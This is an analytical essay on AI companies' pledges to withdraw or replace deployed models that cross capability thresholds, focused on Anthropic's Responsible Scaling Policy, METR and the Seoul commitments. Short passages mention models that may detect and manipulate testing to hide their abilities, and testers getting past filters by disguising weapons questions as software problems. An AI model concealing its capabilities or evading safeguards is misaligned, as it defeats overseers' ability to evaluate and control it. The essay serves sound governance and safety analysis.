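# Promising in advance to withdraw or replace an AI model that crosses a capability threshold

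## What the promise says and where it came from

Some AI companies have promised to replace a public model with a less capable one if the model proves too capable for its safeguards and no temporary fix is enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added the clearest version of this promise to its safety policy in October 2024 and removed it in February 2026.

An invented case shows how the promise would work. A company has been selling access to a model for four months when its biologists discover, in new tests, that the model can coach someone with an ordinary science degree through the difficult steps of making a biological weapon. The company has filters that should catch such conversations, but outside testers get past them in a weekend, and do so again after engineers patch the holes. So the company switches the model off and moves every customer to last year's model, which isn't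 good enough at biology to do the coaching. Some months later, the company brings the newer model back with better filters.

That story illustrates most of the subject's terms. The product is a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing ones. Its coaching ability lies past a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model's existing safeguards are no longer enough. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must apply the *required safeguards*, the protections against misuse and theft set for that level of ability. (Theft matters because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers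 that training produces, can retrain the copy until it stops refusing harmful requests.) A developer publishes its thresholds and required safeguards in a *frontier safety policy*.

The engineers' patches were an attempt at an *interim measure*, a temporary protection until the required safeguards are ready. Switching the model off is *withdrawal*, which means ending access to a model already in use. Anthropic's policy calls this de-deployment. Withdrawal only works while the company controls access, so a company can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published for anyone to download. Last year's model is the *replacement model*, which has to be below the threshold or the swap achieves nothing.

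A company's own researchers and automated systems may continue to use a model after customers lose access to it, which is called *internal deployment*. Anthropic counted employees as users whose access needs safeguards too. Whether a promise to withdraw a model covers internal deployment depends on its wording. This matters because an employee can misuse the model, and a thief can still steal it, after the company stops selling it.

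To be meaningful, a promise like this needs a trigger (what has to be true of the model), an action, someone with the authority to decide that the trigger has been met, and a consequence for the company if it doesn't follow through. The invented company easily met all four requirements, which is probably the least realistic part of the example.

### Four decisions that resemble withdrawal

A company can point to several more ordinary decisions as proof of its caution without ever having taken back something its customers were using.

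If the biologists had made their discovery before the launch and the company had kept the model in the laboratory, it would have been declining to release. The company gives up expected revenue in that case, which can hurt a lot, but nobody outside has to change anything because no hospital or software firm has built on the model yet. If the company had instead kept selling the model but stopped work on its bigger successor until it had better defences against theft, it would have been pausing training, and customers might not have noticed for months.

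Developers treat stopping deployment and stopping development as separate promises. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists them separately in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve companies. It found that Magic and NVIDIA had set conditions for halting development but not for halting deployment, while Amazon, Naver and xAI did the reverse.

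Retiring an old model can look just like withdrawal to its users, because a familiar model disappears in both cases. A company might retire a three-year-old model because hardly anyone still uses it and it is taking up servers. Companies normally pick a retirement date well ahead and move users to something better, whereas withdrawal moves them to something worse at a time nobody chose.

Withdrawing a model that has crossed a capability threshold most closely resembles rolling back a faulty update, as when a company restores last week's version because the new one makes arithmetic mistakes. Both work in much the same way, with users getting an earlier model at short notice. But while the company and its customers are both glad to be rid of a faulty update, a model that has crossed a threshold works fine, quite possibly better than anything else the company sells, and nearly all of its users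 have no interest in weapons and would like to keep it. A rollback also tends to end when engineers find the bug, whereas a withdrawal lasts until the safeguards are adequate for the model's capabilities, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

### Where the idea came from

The promise grew out of METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published that September, when METR was still called ARC Evals. It describes a responsible scaling policy as a document in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to "continue deploying" its systems or keep making them more capable. Because the proposal covers continued deployment, it included models already in use from the beginning.

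METR wanted such a policy to cover five things:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show it was unsafe to go on
- the protections needed to contain the risk
- an evaluation procedure that catches early warning signs
- a response for when a model passes the limits and protections can't improve quickly enough
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer is keeping its word

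A promise to withdraw a model would belong in the response, where METR was fairly vague. It asked whether the developer was ready to pause further improvements in capability, and it asked only for "sufficient caution" with the dangerous model itself. Its worked example about biological weapons is firmer. A developer whose model could help with such weapons would have to ensure, with very high reliability, that no user inside or outside the company could get that help and that nobody could steal the weights. If it couldn't prevent users from getting that help, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, "including internally". If it couldn't secure the weights, it would have to protect them as well as it could and build no more such models until its security improved.

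Anthropic announced its first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page came out. Anthropic (2023) named the help that terrorists or states might get with bioweapons as one of the dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which summarizes the policy for the British government, says its most notable part is perhaps the commitment to pause scaling, or to delay "new models", whenever the company's safety procedures fall behind. The summary is about models that customers don't have yet.

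A year later Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, described its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, or conditional commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. Karnofsky's detailed example is a model that can advise a malicious person, step by step, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He roughly defined the person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and said a "substantial chance" might mean anything above 10 percent.

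Karnofsky's "then" clause sets two requirements. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person trying to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that can't meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even keep a copy. Taken literally, this already covers a model on the market, because the requirements apply for as long as anyone is using it. But the remedy in Karnofsky's general formula is delay, and a company can't delay a launch that has already happened, so someone still has to specify what happens to the model's current users.

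Karnofsky thought the if-then form had a political advantage. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon would get strong protections soon, and people who expect them late or never would be agreeing to little more than some testing. That seems right as a reason to sign, but it gives little reason to think a company would keep its commitment once the condition was met. He didn't claim otherwise, and wrote that in the long run one shouldn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. METR had likewise presented its proposal as a first step and no substitute for regulation.

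The idea became an international agreement on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies had joined by the end of 2025, according to METR.

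AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial archive copy of the full text. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to assess their models against those thresholds throughout each model's life, and to publish the steps they would take if a model met or exceeded a threshold. The strongest commitment comes at the end of the fourth paragraph, where the companies agree, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below the thresholds.

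The Seoul thresholds differ slightly from the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy. A Seoul threshold can be a level of risk, and it applies to the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A capability threshold is defined by what the model can do, and the company responds to it with safeguards. A company that has its safeguards ready can therefore cross a capability threshold without coming near the situation the Seoul commitment describes.

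It is unclear whether that line obliges anyone to withdraw a released model. "Not to deploy" could mean not to launch or not to keep running. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, took the broader view in a comment that the UK government published the same day. He understood the companies to have promised "to halt their models" if the danger was extreme, and to restart them only once they had dealt with it. The demand for assessment across a model's whole life supports this reading, since assessing a model after launch would be of little use if the result could not lead to action. Still, the text contains nothing about ending access or what customers would get in exchange, and the whole agreement is voluntary. It left the details to the policies that each company was to publish before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

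### Why a promise about release isn't enough

A simpler rule would be to test every model thoroughly and release only those that pass. If testing were reliable, developers would have little need to promise to withdraw or replace models after release.

Testers can miss a dangerous ability, though. Karnofsky explained in his paper for the Carnegie Endowment that a model may reveal one only when somebody words the request differently, gives the model extra training (fine-tuning), or connects it to more tools. Trying to bring out everything a model can do is called *elicitation*, and it is hard to know when testers have done enough of it. The paper gives an example from Anthropic's own tests of Claude 3, in which the Opus model scored worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some experimental evaluations of biological design. Anthropic suggested that its testers might have failed to draw out what the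 new model could do. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out fully that a given model has a dangerous ability, which would mean that every release carries some risk.

A model can also gain abilities after launch without any change to its weights. METR's definition of "scaling" included better tools, prompting and fine-tuning, as well as training bigger models. In a footnote on how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, Anthropic estimated that growth in computing power contributed a factor of 4.2 a year, more efficient algorithms a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training a factor of 3, which multiply to about 35. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate for the field as a whole, so a particular old model may not gain that much. But if it is even roughly right, a model that was comfortably below a threshold at launch could be considerably closer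 to it a year later.

The safeguards can also fail. A jailbreak is a pattern of dialogue that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Karnofsky described preventing jailbreaks without training a model to refuse nearly everything as an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. A company might know that its model is over a threshold, release it behind filters that pass every test, and later discover a jailbreak that gets past them. It would then be in the same position as the company in the invented case.

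The usual answer is a safety margin, with a warning level set below the level of capability that would be dangerous. Anthropic's first policy specified a precise margin. The company would test its models each time effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) grew fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the real threshold. It dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The revision that dropped this margin, which was supposed to make withdrawal unnecessary, also introduced the promise to withdraw a model. That doesn't show that the promise replaced the margin, but a developer that can't say how wide its margin is has a stronger reason to decide beforehand what it will do when the margin fails.

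Margins have a drawback, because tests can also overstate what a model can do. A model may do well on a test because it has memorised similar problems from its training data, yet be of little help with a real task in a laboratory. A company that had promised to act on such a result could withdraw a model that was never dangerous, and its customers would bear much of the harm.

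## Anthropic's withdrawal clause, step by step

Anthropic's first policy had a rule for models whose capabilities it had underestimated, but Anthropic didn't plainly promise to withdraw such models until its second policy. The later rule starts more slowly than the earlier one but ends much more firmly.

### The rule in version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model at ASL-3 would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level had its own safeguards, and the company would use tests to detect when a model was getting close to the next level.

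Anthropic also planned for the possibility that testers had underestimated a released model. If it became apparent that the model could pass the next level's tests for dangerous abilities, the company would stop supplying it to new customers. It would then examine how existing customers were using the model and look for risks serious enough to count as a safety emergency. If it found one, it would work rapidly to add the "minimum additional safeguards" that would let it responsibly go on serving those customers. It promised them openness and support, and promised to follow any such emergency with a detailed post-mortem and a change of policy.

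Anthropic mentioned withdrawal only as something it expected to avoid. It wrote that de-deployment "should not be necessary in the majority of deployment cases" because of its sixfold safety buffer. A model that unexpectedly passed the warning tests would probably have used up only part of that buffer.

A company only needs this rule when its testers have made a mistake, and the same mistake would affect the margin. If they underestimated the model's abilities, the model is closer to the real threshold than they thought, and possibly past it. Anthropic (2026) lists some shortcomings of this kind from its first year on the web page where it records changes to the policy. Some of its tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as getting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, it hadn't explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold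 buffer. It judged the risk to be minimal because models were improving fairly smoothly as they grew. That may well have been right for the models of 2024, but it made the buffer partly an assumption.

Version 1.0 also gave little detail about the minority of cases where withdrawal might be necessary. Anthropic didn't name anyone to order a withdrawal, and it didn't mention a replacement model. It did promise to document and test a procedure for restricting access in an extreme emergency, though only for models at ASL-3 or above. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training or a long delay before a launch, but made no similar plan for losing the revenue from a model already on sale.

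### Interim measures

Anthropic replaced that rule with section 6.2, "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", in version 2.0 of the policy on 15 October 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contain the same wording, apart from the numbering of two footnotes. The section stayed in force for about sixteen months, until *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect without it.

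Section 6.2 applies when Anthropic determines that a model needs the ASL-3 safeguards but can't put them in place immediately. Anthropic must then "act promptly" to reduce the risk to an acceptable level while it prepares them. It may start with interim measures, but only if they give "the same level of assurance" as the full standard and are faster or simpler to set up. Anthropic's examples were blocking some of the model's answers, making automated monitoring more sensitive, and switching to a less capable model in one subject only.

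Even if a quick measure is as safe as the full standard, a company probably still has reason to meet the full standard, because a crude measure can achieve that safety by turning away legitimate users. Refusing every question about viruses, for example, would hinder attackers but also nurses and biology students. A company that meets the full ASL-3 deployment standard has several layers of defence, has had experts try to break them (red-teaming), and can spot and repair failures quickly, so it can refuse fewer questions without becoming less safe.

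In a footnote, Anthropic added that when several interim measures satisfied the safety criteria, it would use whichever changed the customers' experience least. Because this preference applies only to measures that satisfy the criteria, it does no harm as long as someone can tell which ones do. That's hard to judge in a hurry, and a company that starts with the least disruptive filter that seems adequate may spend weeks finding out that it needed a broader one.

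Section 6.2 gives no method for judging whether an interim measure provides the same assurance as the full standard. For the full standard, staff have to write a report that documents the safeguards and argues that they are sufficient, and the company has to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. For an interim measure, section 6.2 requires only approval and a plan. It sets no expiry date, so the company could leave the measure in place for years. This matters mainly if the assurance isn't equal, because section 6.2 doesn't require anyone to reassess the measure.

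### Withdrawal, deletion and paused training

Anthropic promised to impose stronger restrictions if interim measures could not "adequately mitigate risk". The whole promise to withdraw and replace a model is two sentences long. Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold, and it could redeploy the original once it was able to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard.

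The promise is much firmer than version 1.0, under which the company would have looked for the least it could add to keep its customers. But the condition for withdrawal is looser than it seems. An interim measure has to give the same level of assurance as the full standard, but the company has to withdraw the model only if it can't reduce the risk adequately. If the company considered a filter adequate but the filter fell short of the standard, it's unclear what the company would have to do. I would be surprised if Anthropic intended this gap, and the stricter reading fits the rest of the section better, but a chief executive who wanted to keep selling the model could read the text the other way.

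The promise also covered fewer dangers than a reader might assume. Only one threshold in version 2.2, on weapons help for people with basic technical backgrounds, required the ASL-3 deployment standard. Anthropic required the ASL-3 security standard for a model that could do all the work of one of its junior researchers, along with a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals. It expected its higher thresholds to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it hadn't yet specified, and section 6.2 mentions only ASL-3. It had set no threshold for cyberattacks but promised to keep assessing the risk. Section 6.2 therefore wouldn't have required Anthropic to withdraw a released model that turned out to be very good at hacking, though the company could still have chosen to act.

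It is also uncertain whether employees would have lost access. Anthropic's deployment standards treat employees as users, which suggests they would have. But in version 2.0 Anthropic began to accept a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use, instead of the intensive red-teaming it required for public systems. So it could probably have argued for keeping a withdrawn model running in-house.

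For security, the interim measure is to store the weights in a single-purpose, isolated network that meets the ASL-3 standard. If no such measure is good enough, the company "will delete model weights". Under version 1.0, if a model passed the next safety level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and executives, including the CEO and the head of information security, would decide whether the danger justified deleting them. Version 2.0 and later versions removed that discretion, at least on paper.

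A company that has deleted a model's weights cannot re-deploy it, so the re-deployment provision can only help a company whose security was good enough but whose filters were not. Making sure that every copy is deleted is also a practical problem, and Anthropic set no deadline for deletion and named nobody to confirm it.

Anthropic could also make deletion less likely by changing the security standard, without changing section 6.2. It did this in a small way in version 2.2. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to guard against. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, along with any insider who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. Anthropic argued that abilities at this level didn't warrant protection against either group. That may be correct, but a company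 vulnerable only to its own engineers could have failed the standard on 13 May 2025 and met it on 14 May without improving its security.

The rest of section 6.2 covers models still in training. While a model needs the ASL-3 security standard and the company hasn't met it, the company won't train another model that is equally or more capable. Staff compare the two models during pretraining, the first stage of training, and pause training if the new model reaches the same effective compute as the existing one. The pause ends when the company has implemented the security standard and established that it is sufficient for the new model.

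The company doesn't also need to meet the deployment standard to continue training. It could therefore withdraw a model because it can't prevent misuse, yet keep training a stronger one under strong security. This makes some sense, since the public can't misuse a model it can't access. But a withdrawal would then disrupt the company's customers more than its plans to develop new models.

Anthropic didn't expect to reach this step. It called the failure of interim measures an "unlikely event", and wrote that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary" because interim protections were available. In 2023 it had been optimistic because it thought a model it had underestimated probably wasn't dangerous yet, but by 2024 it was optimistic because it thought it could probably contain the danger. Containment seems plausible for biological weapons if the company is prepared to block the whole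 subject, but less so if attackers can disguise their questions.

### Who decides and who finds out

The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make nearly all of these decisions. The officer is a staff member responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the company designs and carries out the policy well. Together they determine whether a model is safely below a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, and they approve interim measures. They are also responsible for "any deployment-related issues", which presumably include withdrawal, although Anthropic named no one in the sentences on withdrawal. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgment of either of them, so they would decide what "promptly" means as well as having to act on it.

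They have to share their plan for interim measures with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. Neither body has to approve the plan. Section 6.2 doesn't require anyone to tell either body about a withdrawal, or about a decision not to withdraw a model.

The board has more power over the policy itself, because it approves amendments after consulting the trust. Anthropic promised to publish amendments before they took effect but set no minimum notice period. A board that didn't want to lose a popular model could have changed the clause shortly before the company had to use it. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that it might lower the required safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent ones.

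People outside the company would learn less. The company would notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, again with no deadline. About once a year it would commission an outside review of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, but the review wouldn't cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the CEO had approved a filter and that the board had received the plan without checking whether the filter worked. Employees could report suspected breaches anonymously, and if a report proved true, the company would take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The company would choose that action, and the policy contains no penalty that anyone else could impose.

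Anthropic also promised to write procedures for three kinds of incident and to run exercises to make sure it was ready. The incidents were reaching a capability threshold and having to pause training, a security incident involving the weights, and severe jailbreaks or other vulnerabilities in released models. Preparing for jailbreaks included restricting access in an emergency that the company couldn't handle any other way. This comes close to rehearsing a withdrawal, but staff could practise switching a model off without practising moving all its customers to an older one. The company didn't specify how often it would hold the exercises, and it didn't promise to publish the results or let outsiders watch.

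### The clause with dates

Suppose that the company in the invented case had adopted version 2.2 word for word. It would have to fully reassess any model that became notably more capable, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months' worth of better fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. The company should "ideally" finish the reassessment within about a month. All the dates below are invented.

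| Date | What happens | What the policy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The company finishes a full assessment, concludes that the model is well below the threshold, and starts selling it. | Nobody outside has to agree. |
| 3 July | Biologists using a new technique get the model to coach them through the difficult steps. The officer orders a full reassessment. | The routine one isn't due until September, and the officer could have waited. Sales continue. |
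| 1 August | The CEO and the officer decide that they can no longer show the model to be below the threshold. Training of its larger successor pauses. | The one-month target is only an ideal. |
| 5 August | They approve stricter filters, move the weights to an isolated network, and send the plan to the board and the trust. | "Promptly" has no number attached, and nobody outside has to test the filters. |
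| 11 August | Testers whom the company chose to hire report that they got past the filters over the weekend. Engineers patch the holes. | The company may try as many patches as it likes. |
| 18 August | The testers get through again. The company sends all biology questions to last year's model. | There is no measure of when an interim measure has failed. |
| 26 August | The testers disguise biology questions as software problems and get the coaching. The CEO and the officer give up on interim measures. | The decision is theirs alone. |
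| 28 August | The company withdraws the model and moves every customer to last year's. | There is no deadline for withdrawal, no notice period for customers, and no explicit demand for a fresh test of the older model. |
| 6 October | The company meets the full security standard and resumes training the successor. | The CEO and the officer judge whether the standard is met. |
| 12 December | New filters survive red-teaming, and a further assessment finds that the model doesn't need anything stronger than ASL-3. The CEO and the officer approve the safeguards and inform the board and the trust. | Outside experts may advise, but nobody outside has to approve. |
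| 15 December | The model goes back on sale. | The company may bring it back but doesn't have to, and there is no limit on how long it can stay away. |

The company withdraws the model eight weeks after the biologists' discovery without breaking any rule. For the first four weeks, it is still checking whether the biologists are right, and new customers can sign up as usual. Taking that month is reasonable because tests can overstate what a model can do. But turning away new customers in the meantime would be much less disruptive than withdrawal, and under version 1.0 the company would have done so as soon as the underestimate became apparent.

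The technique that the biologists used in July might also work on the older model, which may not have been tested thoroughly since before its launch. The policy provides for reassessing existing models "as needed", so a careful company would check the older model before moving everyone to it. If that model were also above the threshold, the company would need to find an even weaker one.

Version 1.0 suggested a way to set a deadline. For jailbreaks and similar failures in ASL-3 models, Anthropic could, for example, fix the problem within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If an attacker needed ten weeks to turn a jailbreak into a weapon, the company would have had five. Someone would still have had to estimate the ten weeks, but an outsider could have disputed the estimate. In later versions, Anthropic asked for repairs "promptly enough" to keep the system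 from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to do harm, and gave no figure. A slower company could have spent the whole autumn patching filters and still claimed to be acting promptly.

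## Deciding that a released model has crossed the line

Section 6.2 required Anthropic to withdraw a model only if it concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards and that no interim measure was good enough until those safeguards were ready. The company in the invented case reaches both conclusions fairly easily. Real evidence is usually less clear, and a company that wants to continue selling a model can keep asking for better evidence for a long time.

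### Why a released model can be stronger than its tests

Testers may not have tried as hard as an attacker would. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic told them to test a model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning, expert prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). But they only had to do basic fine-tuning themselves, so that the model followed instructions, used tools and rarely refused. Anthropic's first policy was more specific about effort, and counted a model as ASL-3 if it could do something dangerous either immediately or after extra work costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost.

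Even good tests rely on a forecast. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required testers to judge whether a model would stay below the thresholds "absent surprising advances" in widely available ways of improving it after training. They allowed some safety margin in case a customer or a thief fine-tuned the model in the months after the tests. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that estimating these effects was very difficult.

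A model that recognises when it is being tested is harder to deal with. In 2023 Anthropic worried that some future model with the wrong goals might be aware enough to conceal its abilities. By July 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company was declining to make guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Both passages are about models acting on their own goals, not people misusing them to make weapons, but a model that can hide its abilities in one kind of test can presumably do so in another. Better testers can correct a mistake made by lazy ones, but if the model is hiding its abilities, more testing may produce the same reassuring result, and the first good evidence of them might come from ordinary use.

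### Retesting and the safety buffer

A developer that might have underestimated a model needs to test it again. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full reassessment after a fourfold gain or six months, both measured from the last model that had been fully assessed. A released model's weights don't change, so the six-month condition matters most for it. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure how much the new techniques added to a model's capabilities. If neither condition was met, no further testing was necessary unless the officer ordered it.

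Anthropic's first policy set an interval of three months between assessments. Version 2.0 doubled it because quarterly deadlines had forced teams to keep running evaluations when they could have been improving them. That's a sensible reason, since repeating a weak test doesn't make it informative. But a model that crossed a threshold the week after its assessment could now stay on sale for almost six months before Anthropic had to assess it again.

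The first policy's buffer was meant to make such delays safe. If a model falls just short of the warning level in one test, its successors can gain almost fourfold in effective compute before the next test is due. The dangerous level is six times the warning level, so they would still be about a third below it. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that it could keep training while the evaluations ran.

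Better techniques use up some of that room. Anthropic informally estimated that they add a factor of 3 a year, which is about 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. In the worst case under the first policy, a model could improve by a factor of 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3, between assessments, which is just within the sixfold buffer. With six months between assessments, the factor is about 6.9, which exceeds it. Anthropic never combined the sixfold buffer with the longer interval, because the revision that lengthened the interval also dropped the fixed buffer, and the factor of 3 is too rough to rely on heavily. Still, a promised margin means little unless the developer also says how often it will test.

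Anthropic understandably thought evaluation science was too immature to support a fixed number. To build a sixfold buffer, testers need a task that a model can do with a sixth of the effective compute a dangerous model would need. They can't easily check that they have chosen the right task until somebody trains the dangerous model. Version 2.0 instead required informal forecasts of how much a model's results would improve before the next round of tests. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold gain. These rules better reflect what testers know, but an outsider can't check an informal forecast against a published number.

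### Proving danger or ruling it out

Tests often don't show whether a model near a threshold has crossed it, so it matters what a company does when it doesn't know. It could withdraw or replace the model only once somebody has shown that the model is dangerous, or it could do so whenever it can't show that the model is safely below the threshold.

The first policy was closer to requiring proof of danger. Its rule for an underestimated model took effect only after a positive test result, though a warning test was enough. From version 2.0, staff had to make the case that the model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

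Requiring a developer to rule out danger, rather than acting only on proof of it, makes a large difference when the company has an incentive not to find any. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, a developer can keep a model on sale by testing it badly, because bad tests produce little evidence. If the developer has to rule danger out, bad tests count against it, at least when the people judging the case are strict. At Anthropic, those people were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

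Requiring a developer to rule danger out also means restricting models that are probably harmless. Anthropic expected that there might be "a substantial period" when models weren't demonstrably close to a threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk. Restricting models during that period does little harm if the restriction is a filter that occasionally blocks a legitimate biology question, but much more if the company has no filter ready and must withdraw the whole model. A developer might accept this burden of proof while it has safeguards that are easy to apply, then find it intolerable when it doesn't.

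### The case of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company hadn't determined whether the model needed it. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold to be released with ordinary safeguards, though it had shown some improvement on tasks that stand in for making biological weapons. Opus 4 was clearly better at some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

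After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to protect its next top model this way even if it hadn't established that the model needed it. It said it wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice running them. It also noted that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. The company was still evaluating that next model, Opus 4, at launch, and reserved the right to return to ordinary safeguards if the model turned out not to need more.

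This is good evidence that a company can act on uncertainty without waiting for proof, but weaker evidence that it would withdraw a model on the same grounds. Anthropic made the decision before launch, with the new filters already built, so no customer lost a model. If its biologists had reached the same inconclusive result about a model that had been on sale for months without those filters, the same policy would have required far more expensive steps, starting with interim measures and, if those failed, withdrawal.

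Anthropic also had to establish that Opus 4 didn't need the next standard up, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company ruled out the need for ASL-4 without having publicly defined it. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define each level before reaching the one below. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The objection is partly unfair, because version 2.2 did describe the abilities that Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, such as substantially helping a state weapons programme that already employs experts. Testers can check whether a model has such an ability without knowing what safeguards the model would need. But if Anthropic had later found that Opus 4 had one of these abilities, it would have had no written standard to meet before putting the model back on sale.

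### A threshold that nobody can locate

The weapons threshold is hard to apply precisely. Under an appendix to version 2.2, Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The attackers have funding and up to a year, but start with no specialised expertise. The model crosses the threshold if it helps them "significantly", which Anthropic did not quantify, although Holden Karnofsky had suggested a chance of success above 10 percent. Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and it kept a private list of worrying abilities that it planned to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

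Other developers were not much more exact. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the safety policies in force in September 2025. It found mostly qualitative thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and no clear link between Anthropic's thresholds and particular tests. Anthropic chose this deliberately, arguing that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance and that fixed tests might miss new dangers. Both points are fair, but without a fixed test nobody outside the company can tell whether a given result should have triggered the promise.

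In February 2026 Anthropic said that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick and easy biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. Passing those tests didn't establish that the risk was high either, since somebody who can get good answers about laboratory work may still fail to carry it out. Anthropic had also supported a trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. It said it had applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution in such cases.

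The trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish, which is especially awkward for withdrawal. When a laboratory trial of a new model ends, that model may be a year old, and it is the one the company would want to go back to if it withdrew the newer one. If the result is bad, both models may be over the threshold, and a good result doesn't show that the newer one is under it.

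### The automated research threshold

A second threshold concerns AI systems that speed up the making of better AI systems. It never required withdrawal, but it is the clearest example of how hard it is to write a trigger and then apply it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had two levels for this threshold. The lower was the level of a junior researcher. The higher was AI that would dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic defined as two years' worth of progress in one. The usual gain was about 35 times a year, so the higher level meant a gain of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times, in one year.

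Anthropic reorganised the policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026, and revised how it would apply this threshold on 2 April and again on 8 July. In its log of updates, Anthropic called the April changes "minor". In the policy's own changelog, it described them as mostly clarifications, but said that the changes to this threshold were partly substantive and brought it closer to what the company had meant.

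The July wording in Anthropic's version 3.4 gives two ways to cross the threshold. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if progress in AI doubles in speed and three further conditions hold:

- the new pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models
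- it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power
- the trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even faster acceleration

Doubling the speed again means two years' progress in one, so a ninefold annual gain would have to become an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic rewrote the wording in July because of a case raised in discussion. Suppose that progress has been ninefold a year and would now slow to threefold without AI help, but AI help keeps it at ninefold. By the company's arithmetic, AI has doubled the speed of progress, because two years of threefold progress (3 × 3) now take one year, yet the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it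 wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The decision fits that aim, but it makes the threshold a poor trigger for action against any particular model. A model that is over the line in a year when computing power is plentiful could be under it in a year when chips are scarce. Finding out whether a model has crossed the line requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without it, which testing the model alone can't provide.

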